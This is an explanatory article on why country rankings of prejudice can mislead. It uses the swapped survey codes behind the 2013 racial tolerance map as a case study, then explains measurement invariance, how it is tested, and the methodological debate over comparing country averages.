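# Comparing countries on prejudice when the underlying surveys are not comparable

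## What a country ranking of prejudice measures

Country rankings of prejudice order nations by how hostile their people are towards some group, such as Jews, immigrants or people of another race. Nobody can observe hostility directly, so most compilers use opinion surveys, in which interviewers ask a sample of people in each country the same questions. Others use hate crime counts from police forces and community groups.

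A ranking from 2013 shows how much can go wrong. On 15 May, Max Fisher, who ran the *Washington Post*'s foreign affairs blog, published a world map of racial tolerance covering 81 countries and territories. He used figures from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study whose interviewers show people a list of groups and ask which they would not like to have as neighbours. Fisher coloured each country by the share who picked "people of a different race". Hong Kong had the highest share at 71.8%, followed by Bangladesh at 71.7%, Jordan at 51.4% and India at 43.5%. The share was below 40% everywhere else, and below 5% in Britain, the United States and much of Latin America.

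Fisher took the question from two Swedish economists, Niclas Berggren and Therese Nilsson, who had used it in the journal *Kyklos* to study whether economic freedom goes together with tolerance. According to IBTimes UK (2013), it did for tolerance of homosexuals, but hardly at all for tolerance of other races. Their institute in Stockholm, IFN, noted in *A fascinating map of the world's most and least racially tolerant countries* (2013) that they had left Bangladesh and Hong Kong out of their analysis, so the errors in those two countries' data did not affect their results. A wrong figure also does less harm in a study like theirs than in a ranking, because it mostly blurs the pattern in a correlation across 69 countries, whereas a badly wrong figure in a ranking tends to land at the top or bottom, where readers look.

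### How Hong Kong and Bangladesh came out worst

Ashirul Amin, a Bangladeshi doctoral student in development economics at Tufts University, was baffled by the countries ranked alongside his own and checked the source data. *Painting the Country Red*, in the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star, reports that 17.3% of Bangladeshi respondents objected to neighbours of a different race in 1996, and 71.7% did in the next round of the survey, in 2002. For both figures to be right, tens of millions of people would have had to change their minds in six years. Amin concluded that "yes" and "no" were swapped in the 2002 data.

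A second blogger's post, Dream of Data's *TL;DR* (2013), had meanwhile compared the earliest and latest figures for all 64 countries with more than one survey. Bangladesh was by itself at the edge of the graph. The post credits Amin with finding the cause, with scans of the questionnaire showing that the answer keys were reversed.

A jump on its own proves little, since opinion and the make-up of a sample can both change, but other answers in the same file indicate that the two codes were swapped. The official record, Ahmad's *World Values Survey 2002* (2020), gives code 1 to people who mentioned a group as unwanted and code 2 to people who did not. Read that way, only 29 of 1,500 Bangladeshis minded living next to drug addicts and only 64 minded heavy drinkers, while 1,075 minded neighbours of another race. Two other rounds can be used as a check. IHSN's *World Values Survey 1996, Wave 3*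 (2021), a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, has the 1996 answers on immigrants, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) has the 2018 answers on drug addicts.

| Unwanted as neighbours in Bangladesh | 2002, as coded | 2002, codes inverted | Another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of a different race | 71.7% | 28.3% | 17.3% (1996) |
| Immigrants or foreign workers | 67.1% | 32.9% | 29.5% (1996) |
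| Drug addicts | 1.9% | 98.1% | 81.4% (2018) |

Inverting the codes brings the figure in every row closer to the one from the adjacent survey. It also gives a corrected figure for race of 28.3% (425 of 1,500 people). The Daily Star prints 17.7%, which must be an error, because the same article reports a rise of 11 points since 1996, when the figure was 17.3%.

A Reddit user found Hong Kong's error separately, according to a 19 May update to *Love thy neighbour?* in the South China Morning Post. Ng Chun-hung, the sociologist who ran the 2005 Hong Kong survey, blamed a mistranslation of the answer codes and asked the World Values Survey to withdraw his tables, Choi reported in *Hong Kong not so racist after all as survey errors revealed*. The *Washington Post* corrected Hong Kong's figure to 26.8%.

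That number also looks slightly off, since subtracting 71.8% from 100% gives 28.2%. The most likely explanation is that about 1.4% of the sample gave no usable answer. The columnist Alex Lo gives the corrected split on immigrants as 78% willing and 20.5% unwilling (Lo, in *A sorry truth in faulty racism survey*), which leaves a similar remainder of 1.5%. The Reddit user who put acceptance of other races at 78.1% may have used the figure for immigrants.

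Lo retracted his claim of a day earlier that Hongkongers would rather live beside drug addicts and criminals than beside someone of another race, a result odd enough to have revealed the swap in the data. An anthropologist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong also found the figure believable, telling Choi and Ngo in *We love our neighbours, but only if they're like us* that it was "a fair representation" of the city eight years before. People who already suspect a place of racism have little reason to check a number that confirms their suspicion.

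The oddities were not confined to two places. In *The Cartography of Bullshit*, the journalist Siddhartha Mitter (2013) looked at the nearby question on homosexuals and found that 0.9% of Iranians objected in 2000 and 92.4% in 2007. In Pakistan in 2001, no respondent objected. Mitter treats these figures as errors, and the Iranian pair, at least, looks very much like another swap. That doesn't settle whether the race answers in those files are sound, but Pakistan's 6.5% on race, which Fisher himself called an outlier, deserves some suspicion.

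The mistake still circulates despite the correction. Five years on, the World Values Survey's September 2018 release of the Bangladeshi file still has the codes reversed, so anyone who downloads it and repeats Fisher's steps will get 71.7%. Croatia Week's *Survey Exposes Most Racist Nations, Find Out Where Croatia Sits* still ranks Hong Kong first, using the old figure.

### What the numbers stand for

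Even if the codes had been right, we would still need to ask what the 28.3% measured. Prejudice is a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. Discrimination is behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A landlord may dislike people of another race but let a flat to them because he needs the rent. Another may not dislike them but turn them away because he fears what the other tenants will say. A hate incident is a hostile act with a bias motive, such as painting a slur on a tenant's door, whether or not it is a crime. A hate crime is a criminal offence committed with such a motive, as the country's law defines it. A country can score high on one of these and low on another, so "the most racist country" can mean at least three different things.

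The neighbour question is a loose measure of prejudice. In an article reprinted with Mitter's, Lakshmi Chaudhry and Sandip Roy of the Indian site Firstpost discuss housing societies for Parsis, India's Zoroastrians. A resident who would prefer a Parsi neighbour may be attached to a way of life and have no hostility towards other groups, but the survey would still record him as objecting to them as neighbours.

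Prejudice is a latent variable, meaning that researchers cannot observe it and have to infer it from survey answers. A single survey question or statement, called an item, is a weak basis for that inference because anything peculiar to the item affects the score. According to EasyExpat's summary of his objections, the political scientist Steve Saideman suggested that the map might look different if interviewers had asked about a person of another race marrying into the family.

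The usual remedy is an index, a single score built from several items, so that the peculiarities of any one item matter less. The best-known index of antisemitism, for example, is the share of people who agree with at least 6 of 11 negative statements about Jews. But with this cut-off, a person who agrees with five statements counts the same as one who agrees with none, and a person who agrees with six counts the same as one who agrees with all eleven.

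### Two kinds of error

Every survey figure carries sampling error, the chance difference between the people interviewed and the whole population. For a simple random sample it is easy to work out. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For Bangladesh, with 28.3% of 1,500 people, that is 2.3 points either way. The Hong Kong survey had 1,252 respondents, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2005, Wave 5* (2021), so the margin on its 26.8% is about 2.5 points. The margin on the difference between the two is about 3.3 points, and the difference itself is 1.5. On these data nobody can say which of the two places is the less tolerant. (Real surveys draw people in clusters, village by village, which usually makes the true margins wider.)

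Comparability error is the part of a difference between countries that comes from the measuring and not from the attitude or behaviour. The two add up in a simple way:

observed gap = true gap + comparability error + sampling error.

More interviews reduce only the last term, sampling error. With a million Bangladeshi respondents, the sampling margin would have fallen below a tenth of a point, but the swapped codes would still have put the country 43 points too high. A survey's published margin, 2.6 points in the Bangladeshi record, does not show whether its results are comparable with those of other countries.

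The same record contains subtler problems than swapped codes. Interviewers in Bangladesh normally spoke to the head of the household, or to the next senior member if the head was out. Household heads there are mostly men, often older, so the sample probably differs from one that gives every adult an equal chance. The file also has no category for undecided people. Interviewers had to code an answer for each group on the list, so anyone without a view on race would most naturally have been coded "not mentioned", which counts as tolerance. In Hong Kong, a small share of respondents seem to have been counted as neither "mentioned" nor "not mentioned". Either difference might change a country's rank, though neither is likely to move a figure by 40 points.

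### Who collects the figures

A handful of organisations supply most of the numbers behind published rankings, and they count different things.

| Source | Who runs it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | A network of academics, with a secretariat in Stockholm | Answers on values in almost 100 countries since 1981, including the neighbour item |
| European Social Survey | A research consortium of European states, based in London | Answers on social attitudes, normally every two years since 2002, including views on immigration |
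| Eurobarometer | The European Commission and the European Parliament | Answers from EU residents, including how comfortable they would be with a colleague from a given group |
| ADL Global 100 | The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation in the United States | The share of adults who call at least 6 of 11 negative statements about Jews "probably true" |
| OSCE hate crime reports | The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | Hate crimes that governments report, with incidents from civil society groups shown separately |

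Methods vary even within one of these sources. The World Values Survey sets common rules, including an effective sample of at least 1,000 people per country for its 2005–2009 round (Inglehart, Haerpfer and colleagues (2020), in *World Values Survey Wave 5 (2005-2009)*). But national teams do the fieldwork, and Ng described the project to Choi as "a rather loose network of scholars" whose methods depended on what each could afford.

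### What a ranking needs

A ranking reliably orders countries by prejudice only if respondents in every country have the same concept in mind when they answer, and people with equal prejudice get equal scores wherever they live. The gap between two countries must also be larger than the error in measuring it.

Fisher's map had problems on all of these counts. What counts as another "race" varies from country to country. The survey varied too. Mitter points out that some of the figures dated from as far back as 1990, and that the list that included "a different race" differed between countries, with Zoroastrians on it in Iran and witchdoctors in Tanzania. Many countries were also only a few points apart. These problems would have been worth testing, but the map had a more basic error, because the data for its two worst-placed countries did not record people's actual answers.

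Correcting the codes does not show that any country is free of prejudice. York Chow wrote in *Racist Hong Kong is still a fact* that more than a quarter of the city's respondents had still objected to a neighbour of another race. The correction also leaves Jordan and India highest on the map, based on the same single survey question.

The item is still in use. About a decade later, the Policy Institute at King's College London compared two dozen countries on it. From the results, UnHerd reported that Britain was among the least racist countries in the world, since only 2% of Britons had objected. The British sample was 3,056 people, according to King's College London's *Love thy neighbour*, so the sampling margin on the 2% is about half a percentage point. That margin does not account for the possibility that a Briton and a Jordanian with the same feelings about their neighbours would give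 an interviewer different answers.

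## Measurement invariance: when the same score means the same attitude

To find out whether a Briton and a Jordanian with the same feelings would give the same answers, researchers need a model of how a feeling turns into an answer. The usual one is a short equation, which Nickel and Weber (2024), in *Measurement Invariance and Quality of Attitudes Towards Immigration*, apply to the European Social Survey:

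answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The attitude is the latent variable, or factor. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero. An attitude has no natural zero, so researchers choose one; Nickel and Weber put it at the German average. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects a person's answer, such as a bad mood or a misheard word. In a sample of a thousand or more people these errors mostly cancel out, so a country's average answer is close to its intercept plus its loading times its average attitude.

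Measurement invariance holds if the intercept and the loading are the same in every country. If either differs, two countries can swap places in a ranking.

### How a ranking comes out backwards

Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree with a hostile statement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Country A's average attitude is 0.2 and country B's is 0.0, where higher means more hostile, so A is more prejudiced. The loading is 1 in both countries, but the intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.4 in B, perhaps because B's translation is milder and easier to agree with.

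- A's average answer: 3.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2
- B's average answer: 3.4 + 1 × 0.0 = 3.4

B now looks more prejudiced than A, although A is actually more prejudiced. The true gap (A minus B) is +0.2, the comparability error is −0.4, and the observed gap is their sum, −0.2. A comparability error can also hide a true gap. If B's intercept were 3.2, both countries would score 3.2.

With unequal loadings, the size of the error depends on the attitude itself. Suppose both intercepts are 3.0 and the average attitude is 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B, so that A is again more prejudiced. If the loading is 0.5 in A and 1 in B, A scores 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.2 and B scores 3.0 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.3, so the order is wrong again. People with an attitude of zero would answer alike in both countries, but the further their attitude is from zero, the more their answers would differ.

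Unequal loadings also distort estimated relationships. If a university degree lowers hostility by 0.2 in both countries, the average answer falls by 0.1 in A and by 0.2 in B. A researcher who compared the answers directly would conclude that education reduces hostility twice as much in B.

### What each level of invariance allows

Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each adding a restriction to the one before.

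| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same items reflect the same attitude | No scores yet, only whether the items belong together |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Relationships, such as how strongly education goes with the attitude |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average levels, and therefore ranks |

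If two surveys were thermometers, configural invariance would mean only that both measure temperature. Metric invariance would mean that a degree is the same size on both, as it is in Celsius and kelvin, so you could compare a five-degree rise in one room with a five-degree rise in another. But if one showed 20 and the other 280, you couldn't tell which room was warmer until you knew where each scale had its zero. (280 kelvin is 7°C, so the room with the lower number is warmer.) Scalar invariance would mean that the zeros match too.

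Metric invariance allows researchers to compare covariances and regression slopes across countries, but not necessarily plain correlations, which also depend on how much random error each country's answers contain.

A country ranking compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance or something close to it. Many studies establish only metric invariance. For example, *National identity as a lens on social inequality* examines how people's ideas of national belonging relate to wanting employers to favour natives. The loadings were similar enough across countries, but the intercepts were not, so the researchers compared the strength of the links across countries and advised against comparing average levels.

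### How researchers test for it

Researchers cannot measure an intercept directly because they cannot observe the attitude, but they can check whether a country's answers to several items are consistent with one another. The first example can be extended with two more items that have a loading of 1 and an intercept of 3.0 in both countries.

| Item | A's average | B's average | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
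| 1 (intercept 3.4 in B) | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

If all the intercepts were equal, a single gap in attitude would explain all three rows. No single gap can be both +0.2 and −0.2, so at least one intercept must differ. A simple index of the three items gives A 3.2 and B 3.13. This is better than item 1 alone because the order is right, but the gap is only a third of its true size.

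The most common test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the equation to all countries at once. Analysts first let every country have its own loadings and intercepts. Then they force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts as well. Each restriction makes the model fit the data worse, so analysts check how much worse. The traditional chi-square test is a poor guide because, with tens of thousands of respondents, it flags differences too small to matter.

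Most analysts therefore rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while allowing for the model's complexity, and 0 is perfect. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical distance between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. *The Comparability of Attitudes Toward Immigration in the European Social Survey* (Davidov, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2015) uses thresholds that Fang Chen derived from simulations in 2007. For samples of more than 300, a restriction fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01 and raises either the RMSEA by more than 0.015 or the SRMR by more than 0.03 (for loadings) or 0.01 (for intercepts).

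These indices assess the model as a whole, so a model can pass with one badly behaved item in one country, and a complicated model can fail with no serious fault. Some analysts therefore also estimate how far each loading and intercept would move if it were not forced to be equal across countries. Analysts choose how large a move counts as a problem. For intercepts, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 and Nickel and Weber set it at 0.15, in standardised units.

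When full invariance fails, an analyst can settle for partial invariance by letting the troublesome items vary across countries and holding the rest equal. In the table above, freeing item 1 leaves items 2 and 3, which give the correct gap of −0.2. Traditionally, at least two items must have equal loadings and intercepts, though Nickel and Weber cite more recent simulations in which one was enough. With only one, the comparison of averages depends entirely on that item. Even with two, the method assumes that the items that agree are the unbiased ones. If items 2 and 3 shared a bias and item 1 were unbiased, the table would look the same and the analyst would free the wrong item.

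Some methodologists think exact equality is too strict a requirement. Thirty countries are unlikely to have identical intercepts, and tiny differences do little harm. Bayesian approximate invariance allows for such differences. The analyst assumes in advance that the difference between any two countries' parameters is probably near zero, with a small variance, usually 0.05, which simulations suggest is safe. That is a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the analyst expects 95% of differences to be smaller than about 0.44. If the units were the same, the intercept gap of 0.4 in the first example would fall inside that range. The method can give good averages overall, because small differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out across items, but two countries with similar averages could still be ranked in the wrong order.

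To check the fit, the software generates new data from the fitted model and compares how well the real and generated data fit it. The result, a probability called the posterior predictive p-value, is near 0.5 if both fit about equally well and near 0 if the real data fit much worse. The software also gives a 95% interval for the difference in misfit, which should contain zero if the model fits well.

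Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, starts from the model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets the country averages so that most parameters nearly match and a few differ a lot. In the table, it would give a gap of −0.2 and assign all the disagreement to item 1, rather than give the average gap of −0.07, which leaves every item slightly out of line. The analyst then counts the parameters that still differ. According to *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025), Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually valid if no more than 20% of parameters differ, and later accepted higher shares.

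All of these tests can detect an item that is biased differently from the others, but not a bias that all the items share. Suppose that a tendency to agree raises B's score by 0.4 on all three items. B then scores 3.4 on every item and A scores 3.2. The tests detect no problem because the gap between the countries is the same on every item, but the order of the countries is still backwards, since B would score 3.0 without the bias.

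Bratt used the European Social Survey to check whether an invariance test would detect a real difference in how countries collected their data. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept their interviewers. People probably answer more frankly without an interviewer, so scores from the two groups of countries should not be strictly comparable. Bratt tested the survey's questions on trust and concluded that passing an invariance test does not guarantee that the measures are comparable.

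### Results for attitudes to immigration

Davidov and colleagues tested a single scale made up of three items from the European Social Survey. Respondents said how many immigrants their country should let in from each of three groups: people of the same race or ethnic group as the majority, people of a different one, and people from poorer countries outside Europe. The four possible answers ranged from "allow many" to "allow none". The data cover 271,220 people born in the country where they were interviewed, in 35 countries and six survey rounds between 2002 and 2013.

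The test could not assess configural invariance. The three-item model has as many free parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain, so it fits any data perfectly. Any evidence has to come from the stricter levels of invariance. The loading of the item on immigrants of the same race varied between countries in every round, so the researchers allowed it to differ. The loadings then passed on two of the three fit indices.

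The intercepts were the bigger problem. In the first round, requiring equal intercepts on the two remaining items barely changed the fit. By the sixth round, it raised the RMSEA from 0.068 to 0.130, about four times the permitted increase. In the item-by-item check, 9% of countries were out of line in the first round, 42% in the sixth, and roughly 30% on average. Hungary and Estonia were each out of line in five of the six rounds, which is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

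All six rounds passed the approximate test. The p-values ranged from 0.057 to 0.422, and oddly the lowest came from the first round, where the exact test had found the fewest problems. The researchers acknowledged that there is no agreed minimum for the p-value, and that their Bayesian method treats answers on a four-point scale as if they were continuous. They also ranked the countries by the exact model, the approximate model and raw scores, and the three rankings correlated above 0.95 in every round. They concluded that the exact test was too strict and that researchers can compare the countries' averages.

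Nickel and Weber studied different items from the same survey, and their results were less reassuring. The items ask whether immigration is bad or good for the economy, whether it undermines or enriches cultural life, and whether it makes the country a worse or a better place to live, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They analysed nine rounds, with 390,276 people in 38 countries. The loadings were equal almost everywhere except in Finland. The intercepts were equal only within groups of countries, and the largest group contained between 26% and 52% of the countries, depending on the round.

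Nickel and Weber had to free 28% of the intercepts for the economy item, the highest share of any item, compared with 13% for the item on whether the country is a better place to live. They suspect that some people hear "immigration" and think of skilled workers while others think of illegal migration. Raw averages on this scale are therefore not a safe basis for ranking countries. Citing partial invariance, Nickel and Weber still compared the countries' latent averages and found Sweden and Iceland consistently the most favourable to immigration.

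The two studies used different items and different standards, so they do not contradict each other. To judge a claim that the survey's immigration scale is comparable, we need to know which items, countries and test it refers to. Nickel and Weber's review of earlier work includes a study by Francesca Borgonovi and Artur Pokropek of 18 countries between 2010 and 2016. That study found scalar invariance over time within each country but only metric invariance between countries, so a researcher could compare a country's average scores over time but not with those of other countries.

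Results are more mixed for a special set of questions in the 2014–15 round. In *The cross-country measurement comparability in the immigration module*, Davidov, Cieciuch and Schmidt (2018) tested three scales on 28,221 people in 15 countries.

| Scale | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to letting people in | Different race, Jews, Muslims, Gypsies | Passed the approximate test in 12 countries, after the model fitted poorly in France, Ireland and Slovenia |
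| Realistic threat | Jobs, taxes and services, crime, the economy | Passed the approximate test in 13 countries, without Finland and Sweden |
| Conditions for entry | Education, language, Christian background, being white, skills, way of life | Failed the approximate test even among the seven countries where the model fitted |

None of the three scales passed the exact test for intercepts. The threat scale narrowly passed the approximate test, with a p-value of 0.041, but only after the researchers removed Sweden. Dropping a country is a reasonable way to find out where a scale works, but the result then applies only to the countries that remain. A ranking of opposition to immigration that leaves out France, Ireland and Slovenia might be sound and still not meet the needs of the person who asked for it. The scale on entry conditions probably failed because countries need different things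 from immigrants, so asking that immigrants have work skills, for instance, may not express the same attitude everywhere.

### Results for ageism and blatant prejudice

Seddig, Maskileyson and Davidov (2020), in *The comparability of measures in the ageism module*, ran a similar test on measures of prejudice against age groups, using answers from 56,602 people in 29 countries in 2008–09. Two scales cover whether "most people" see those in their 20s and those over 70 as friendly, competent, moral and worthy of respect. A third covers the respondent's own experience of age discrimination. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI from 0.954 to 0.858, a drop far beyond the limit of 0.01.

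The researchers then turned to alignment. By one guideline, fewer than 29% of the intercepts should differ between countries. The shares were 43% for views of people in their 20s, 66% for views of people over 70 and 53% for experiences of discrimination. The usual advice when a scale exceeds the limit is to run a simulation, which generates hundreds of artificial surveys on the assumption that the aligned results are true and checks how well the method recovers the country averages. With at least 1,000 people per country, the recovered averages correlated with the assumed ones above 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the scales were comparable after all.

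This evidence is limited because the simulation shows only that alignment can recover the averages if it is right about the intercepts, which is in doubt. Bratt adds that the simulation treated answers on the age discrimination scale as continuous, although they were heavily skewed because most people reported no discrimination. Bratt also notes that a correlation of 0.98 across 29 countries can hide a large error in one or two of them.

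The ageism scales may not measure respondents' own prejudice, since someone who says that most people see the old as incompetent may not share that view. The survey also included items on hostile and patronising prejudice, which were the closest to measuring prejudice itself, but they did not form a common factor in preliminary analyses, so Seddig and colleagues could not test them for invariance.

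Some well-known scales fail at the lowest level of invariance. The psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Roel Meertens devised a widely used scale of blatant prejudice, part of which covers feelings of threat and rejection. *Scale Characteristics of Intercultural Competence Measures* reports a test of five of these items in several national samples. Even the basic structure did not hold, so the items provide no common scale on which to compare the countries. The model's RMSEA was 0.160, about twice what analysts usually accept, and the model also fitted badly within the Hungarian sample on its own.

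### A single factor across a hundred countries

The studies above cover Europe. World rankings rely on surveys such as the World Values Survey, and Evans and Kelley (2019), in *Prejudice Against Immigrants Symptomizes a Larger Syndrome*, seem to offer some support for them. They pooled that survey with the European Values Study, which gave them about 448,000 people in 101 countries for the question on immigrants as neighbours. In a factor analysis of groups that people might not want as neighbours, the loadings were 0.68 for immigrants, 0.70 for people of a different race, 0.65 for Muslims and 0.64 for people of a different religion, but only about 0.3 for homosexuals and right-wing extremists. Evans and Kelley concluded that one underlying ethno-religious prejudice produces the four answers with higher loadings, and that it differs from dislike on moral or political grounds.

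That is useful evidence that people who object to one ethnic or religious group tend to object to others, but it doesn't show that the countries' scores are comparable. Evans and Kelley report one set of loadings for all respondents pooled, and no test of whether the loadings, let alone the intercepts, are equal across countries. They also don't report fit indices, which they considered inappropriate because they had filled in missing answers statistically.

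Their own table of correlations suggests that even the factor structure varies. If one factor explains the answers, the correlation between two items should be about the product of their loadings. For the immigrant and race items that is 0.68 × 0.70, or 0.48, which matches the pooled data. But the correlation is 0.72 in Rwanda, 0.15 in Pakistan, 0.06 in Bahrain and −0.06 in Malaysia. In Malaysia the race and religion items correlate at 0.67, while neither correlates positively with the immigrant item. Malaysians seem to have treated objections to foreign workers as separate from objections to other races and religions.

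Correlations between yes/no items normally vary somewhat, because two items can't correlate strongly if many more people say yes to one than to the other. That limit does not explain a correlation of zero.

A shared factor also gives no information about levels. Evans and Kelley rank countries by an average of the race and immigrant items, and Bangladesh comes third from the bottom, with 44% objecting. Averaging both items over 1996 and 2002 gives 46% with the swapped codes and 27% with the codes corrected, so the 2002 error appears to be in their data too. The factor analysis could not have revealed it, because swapping "yes" and "no" on both items leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Bangladesh's correlation of 0.52 looks ordinary, although the 2002 figures behind it are about 40 points too high on average.

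A proper test would follow the steps described earlier. *The Structure of Prejudice and Its Relation to Party Preferences in Belgium* is a good model. The plan was to compare the structure, then the loadings, then the intercepts of "generalised prejudice" in Flanders and Wallonia, and to require at least equal loadings before treating it as the same thing in both, even though they are regions of one country.

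Worldwide studies often have to assume measurement invariance because they cannot establish it. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) calls it the study's central assumption and advises readers to treat country results on social liberalism "as an ordering rather than a measurement". That is sensible advice about the size of the gaps between countries, but the order may also be wrong. In the first example above, one unequal intercept was enough to reverse it. Comparisons within a country, such as between graduates and school-leavers, are safer because both groups answered the same questionnaire, though they still assume that both groups understood it in the same way.

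### Why a single item cannot be tested

Every test described here compares items with one another, so it needs several items. A single item gives only one average per country, which depends on both the item's intercept and the country's attitude. With a loading of 1, an average of 3.4 could come from an intercept of 3.4 and an attitude of 0.0, or from an intercept of 3.0 and an attitude of 0.4. Any pair that adds up to 3.4 fits equally well. Surveying more people would make the average more precise but would not show how much of it comes from the attitude.

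Two items are only a little better, because if they disagree, the analyst knows that something differs between the countries but can't tell which item is at fault. In their study of the 2014–15 questions, Davidov and colleagues left out all concepts that the survey measured with only one or two items, and they advise caution in comparing countries on those concepts.

An index built from 11 statements, like the one on antisemitism, can be tested for measurement invariance. The question about neighbours of a different race cannot be tested this way when it is used alone, as it was on Fisher's map and in the comparison by King's College London. The question may still work well enough in many countries, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people what they took a question to mean and how they arrived at their answer.

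## Whether a failed invariance test rules out comparison

Scales of attitudes to immigrants or old people often fail the test of equal intercepts, so a lot depends on what follows from a failure. Many methodologists conclude that nobody should compare the country averages. Their argument runs:

1. Researchers may compare countries' average answers only if the items have equal intercepts in every country.
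2. The test shows that the intercepts are unequal.
3. So researchers may not compare the averages.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, defend the first premise and regret that only a very small share of comparative studies in sociology and political science test for invariance before comparing. Aleman, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative political science and measurement invariance*, are a little more lenient. They accept partial invariance for comparing the averages that the model estimates for the attitude itself, but not for comparing raw scores.

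*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses this argument against a worldwide comparison of trust in scientists. In one of its two analyses, a country was tested for invariance only if the measurement model fitted that country's own data, so a country could be excluded before it was compared with any other.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

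### When the answer scale causes the failure

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, dispute the usual inference from the second premise, that people in different countries understood the items differently. They argue that a main source of non-invariance is arithmetic. Survey answers have a lowest and a highest option, so when a country's average is close to either end, the answers have little room to vary, which weakens the correlations between items.

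Answers to two yes/no questions can correlate more weakly in one country than in another just because fewer people say yes. Suppose that each answer depends on an underlying leaning, that the leanings follow a bell curve, and that the two leanings correlate at 0.5 in every country. The answers then correlate at 0.33 in a country where half the people say yes to each question, but at 0.15 where only 2% do, as in Britain on neighbours of a different race. A factor analysis of the raw answers would find weaker loadings in the second country, although people in both understood the questions in the same way. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) reports this pattern in survey items on sexual emancipation, where differences between countries' factor solutions reflected little more than how widely the answers were spread.

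In their response, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) point out that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models estimate the correlation between the leanings, which in the example is 0.5 in both countries. So the arithmetic objection mainly affects tests that treat a short answer scale as continuous. But with 1,000 respondents and 2% saying yes to each question, only three or four people would say yes to both, and the models' estimate would depend heavily on them.

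Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, answered with a mathematical proof that differences between averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They may well be right about very lopsided items. The arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the differing intercepts of the immigration items that Nickel and Weber tested, because those items have eleven answer options and country averages mostly well away from either end. Even where the arithmetic explains a failed test, it only removes a reason for thinking that the averages are not comparable, without giving a reason for thinking that they are.

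### Checking a scale against facts from outside the survey

Welzel's positive argument for comparison relies on evidence from outside the questionnaire. He first made it in 2016 with Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey for many years. Rudnev (2016) objected in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, having tried to test Inglehart's index of self-expression values across countries and found so much non-invariance that his models did not converge. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that scholars who look only for "internal coherence" throw out scales that have strong "external linkages". On this view, a scale works if its country averages relate to other facts about countries as theory predicts, whatever the invariance test finds.

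In the usual model of a scale, an attitude causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the items add up to the thing measured. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which a researcher measures by adding up the units, without needing beer drinkers to drink wine as well. An index of prejudice could likewise be a total of separate hostilities to separate groups. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason to think of values this way, and Aleman and colleagues add that data from a single round of surveys cannot show which model is right. Even a formative total needs comparable items. If one country counts pints and another counts small glasses, the totals are not comparable.

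Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over thousands of people removes most measurement error. Averaging does remove most random error, but not the bias from unequal intercepts.

An invented example shows what a correlation with an outside variable can and cannot establish. People in five countries, P to T, answer a prejudice scale from 1 to 5, with a loading of 1 in each country. The average answer is lower in wealthier countries, as many theories would predict.

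| Country | Wealth rank (1 = poorest) | True attitude | Intercept | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | +0.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Q | 2 | −0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| R | 3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| S | 4 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| T | 5 | +0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

True attitudes do not correlate with wealth, but average answers correlate with wealth rank at −0.85, which could be mistaken for strong support for the scale. This correlation comes entirely from the intercepts, which might fall with wealth if, for example, people in poorer countries were more inclined to agree with any statement. T is as prejudiced as P but appears to be the second least prejudiced country.

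With a loading of 1, the covariances simply add up:

cov(average answer, wealth) = cov(attitude, wealth) + cov(intercept, wealth).

A researcher sees only the left-hand side. If the intercepts are unrelated to wealth, the correlation is evidence that the scale measures the attitude, and noise in the intercepts will have weakened the correlation. If the intercepts vary with wealth, they can produce the correlation on their own. Meuleman and colleagues make this point in their main reply, arguing that validating a scale by outside correlates already assumes that the averages are comparable.

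Bias can also hide a real relationship. Suppose that from P to T, true prejudice falls from +0.2 to −0.2 while the intercepts rise from 3.0 to 3.4, both in equal steps. Every country then averages 3.2, and prejudice appears unrelated to wealth.

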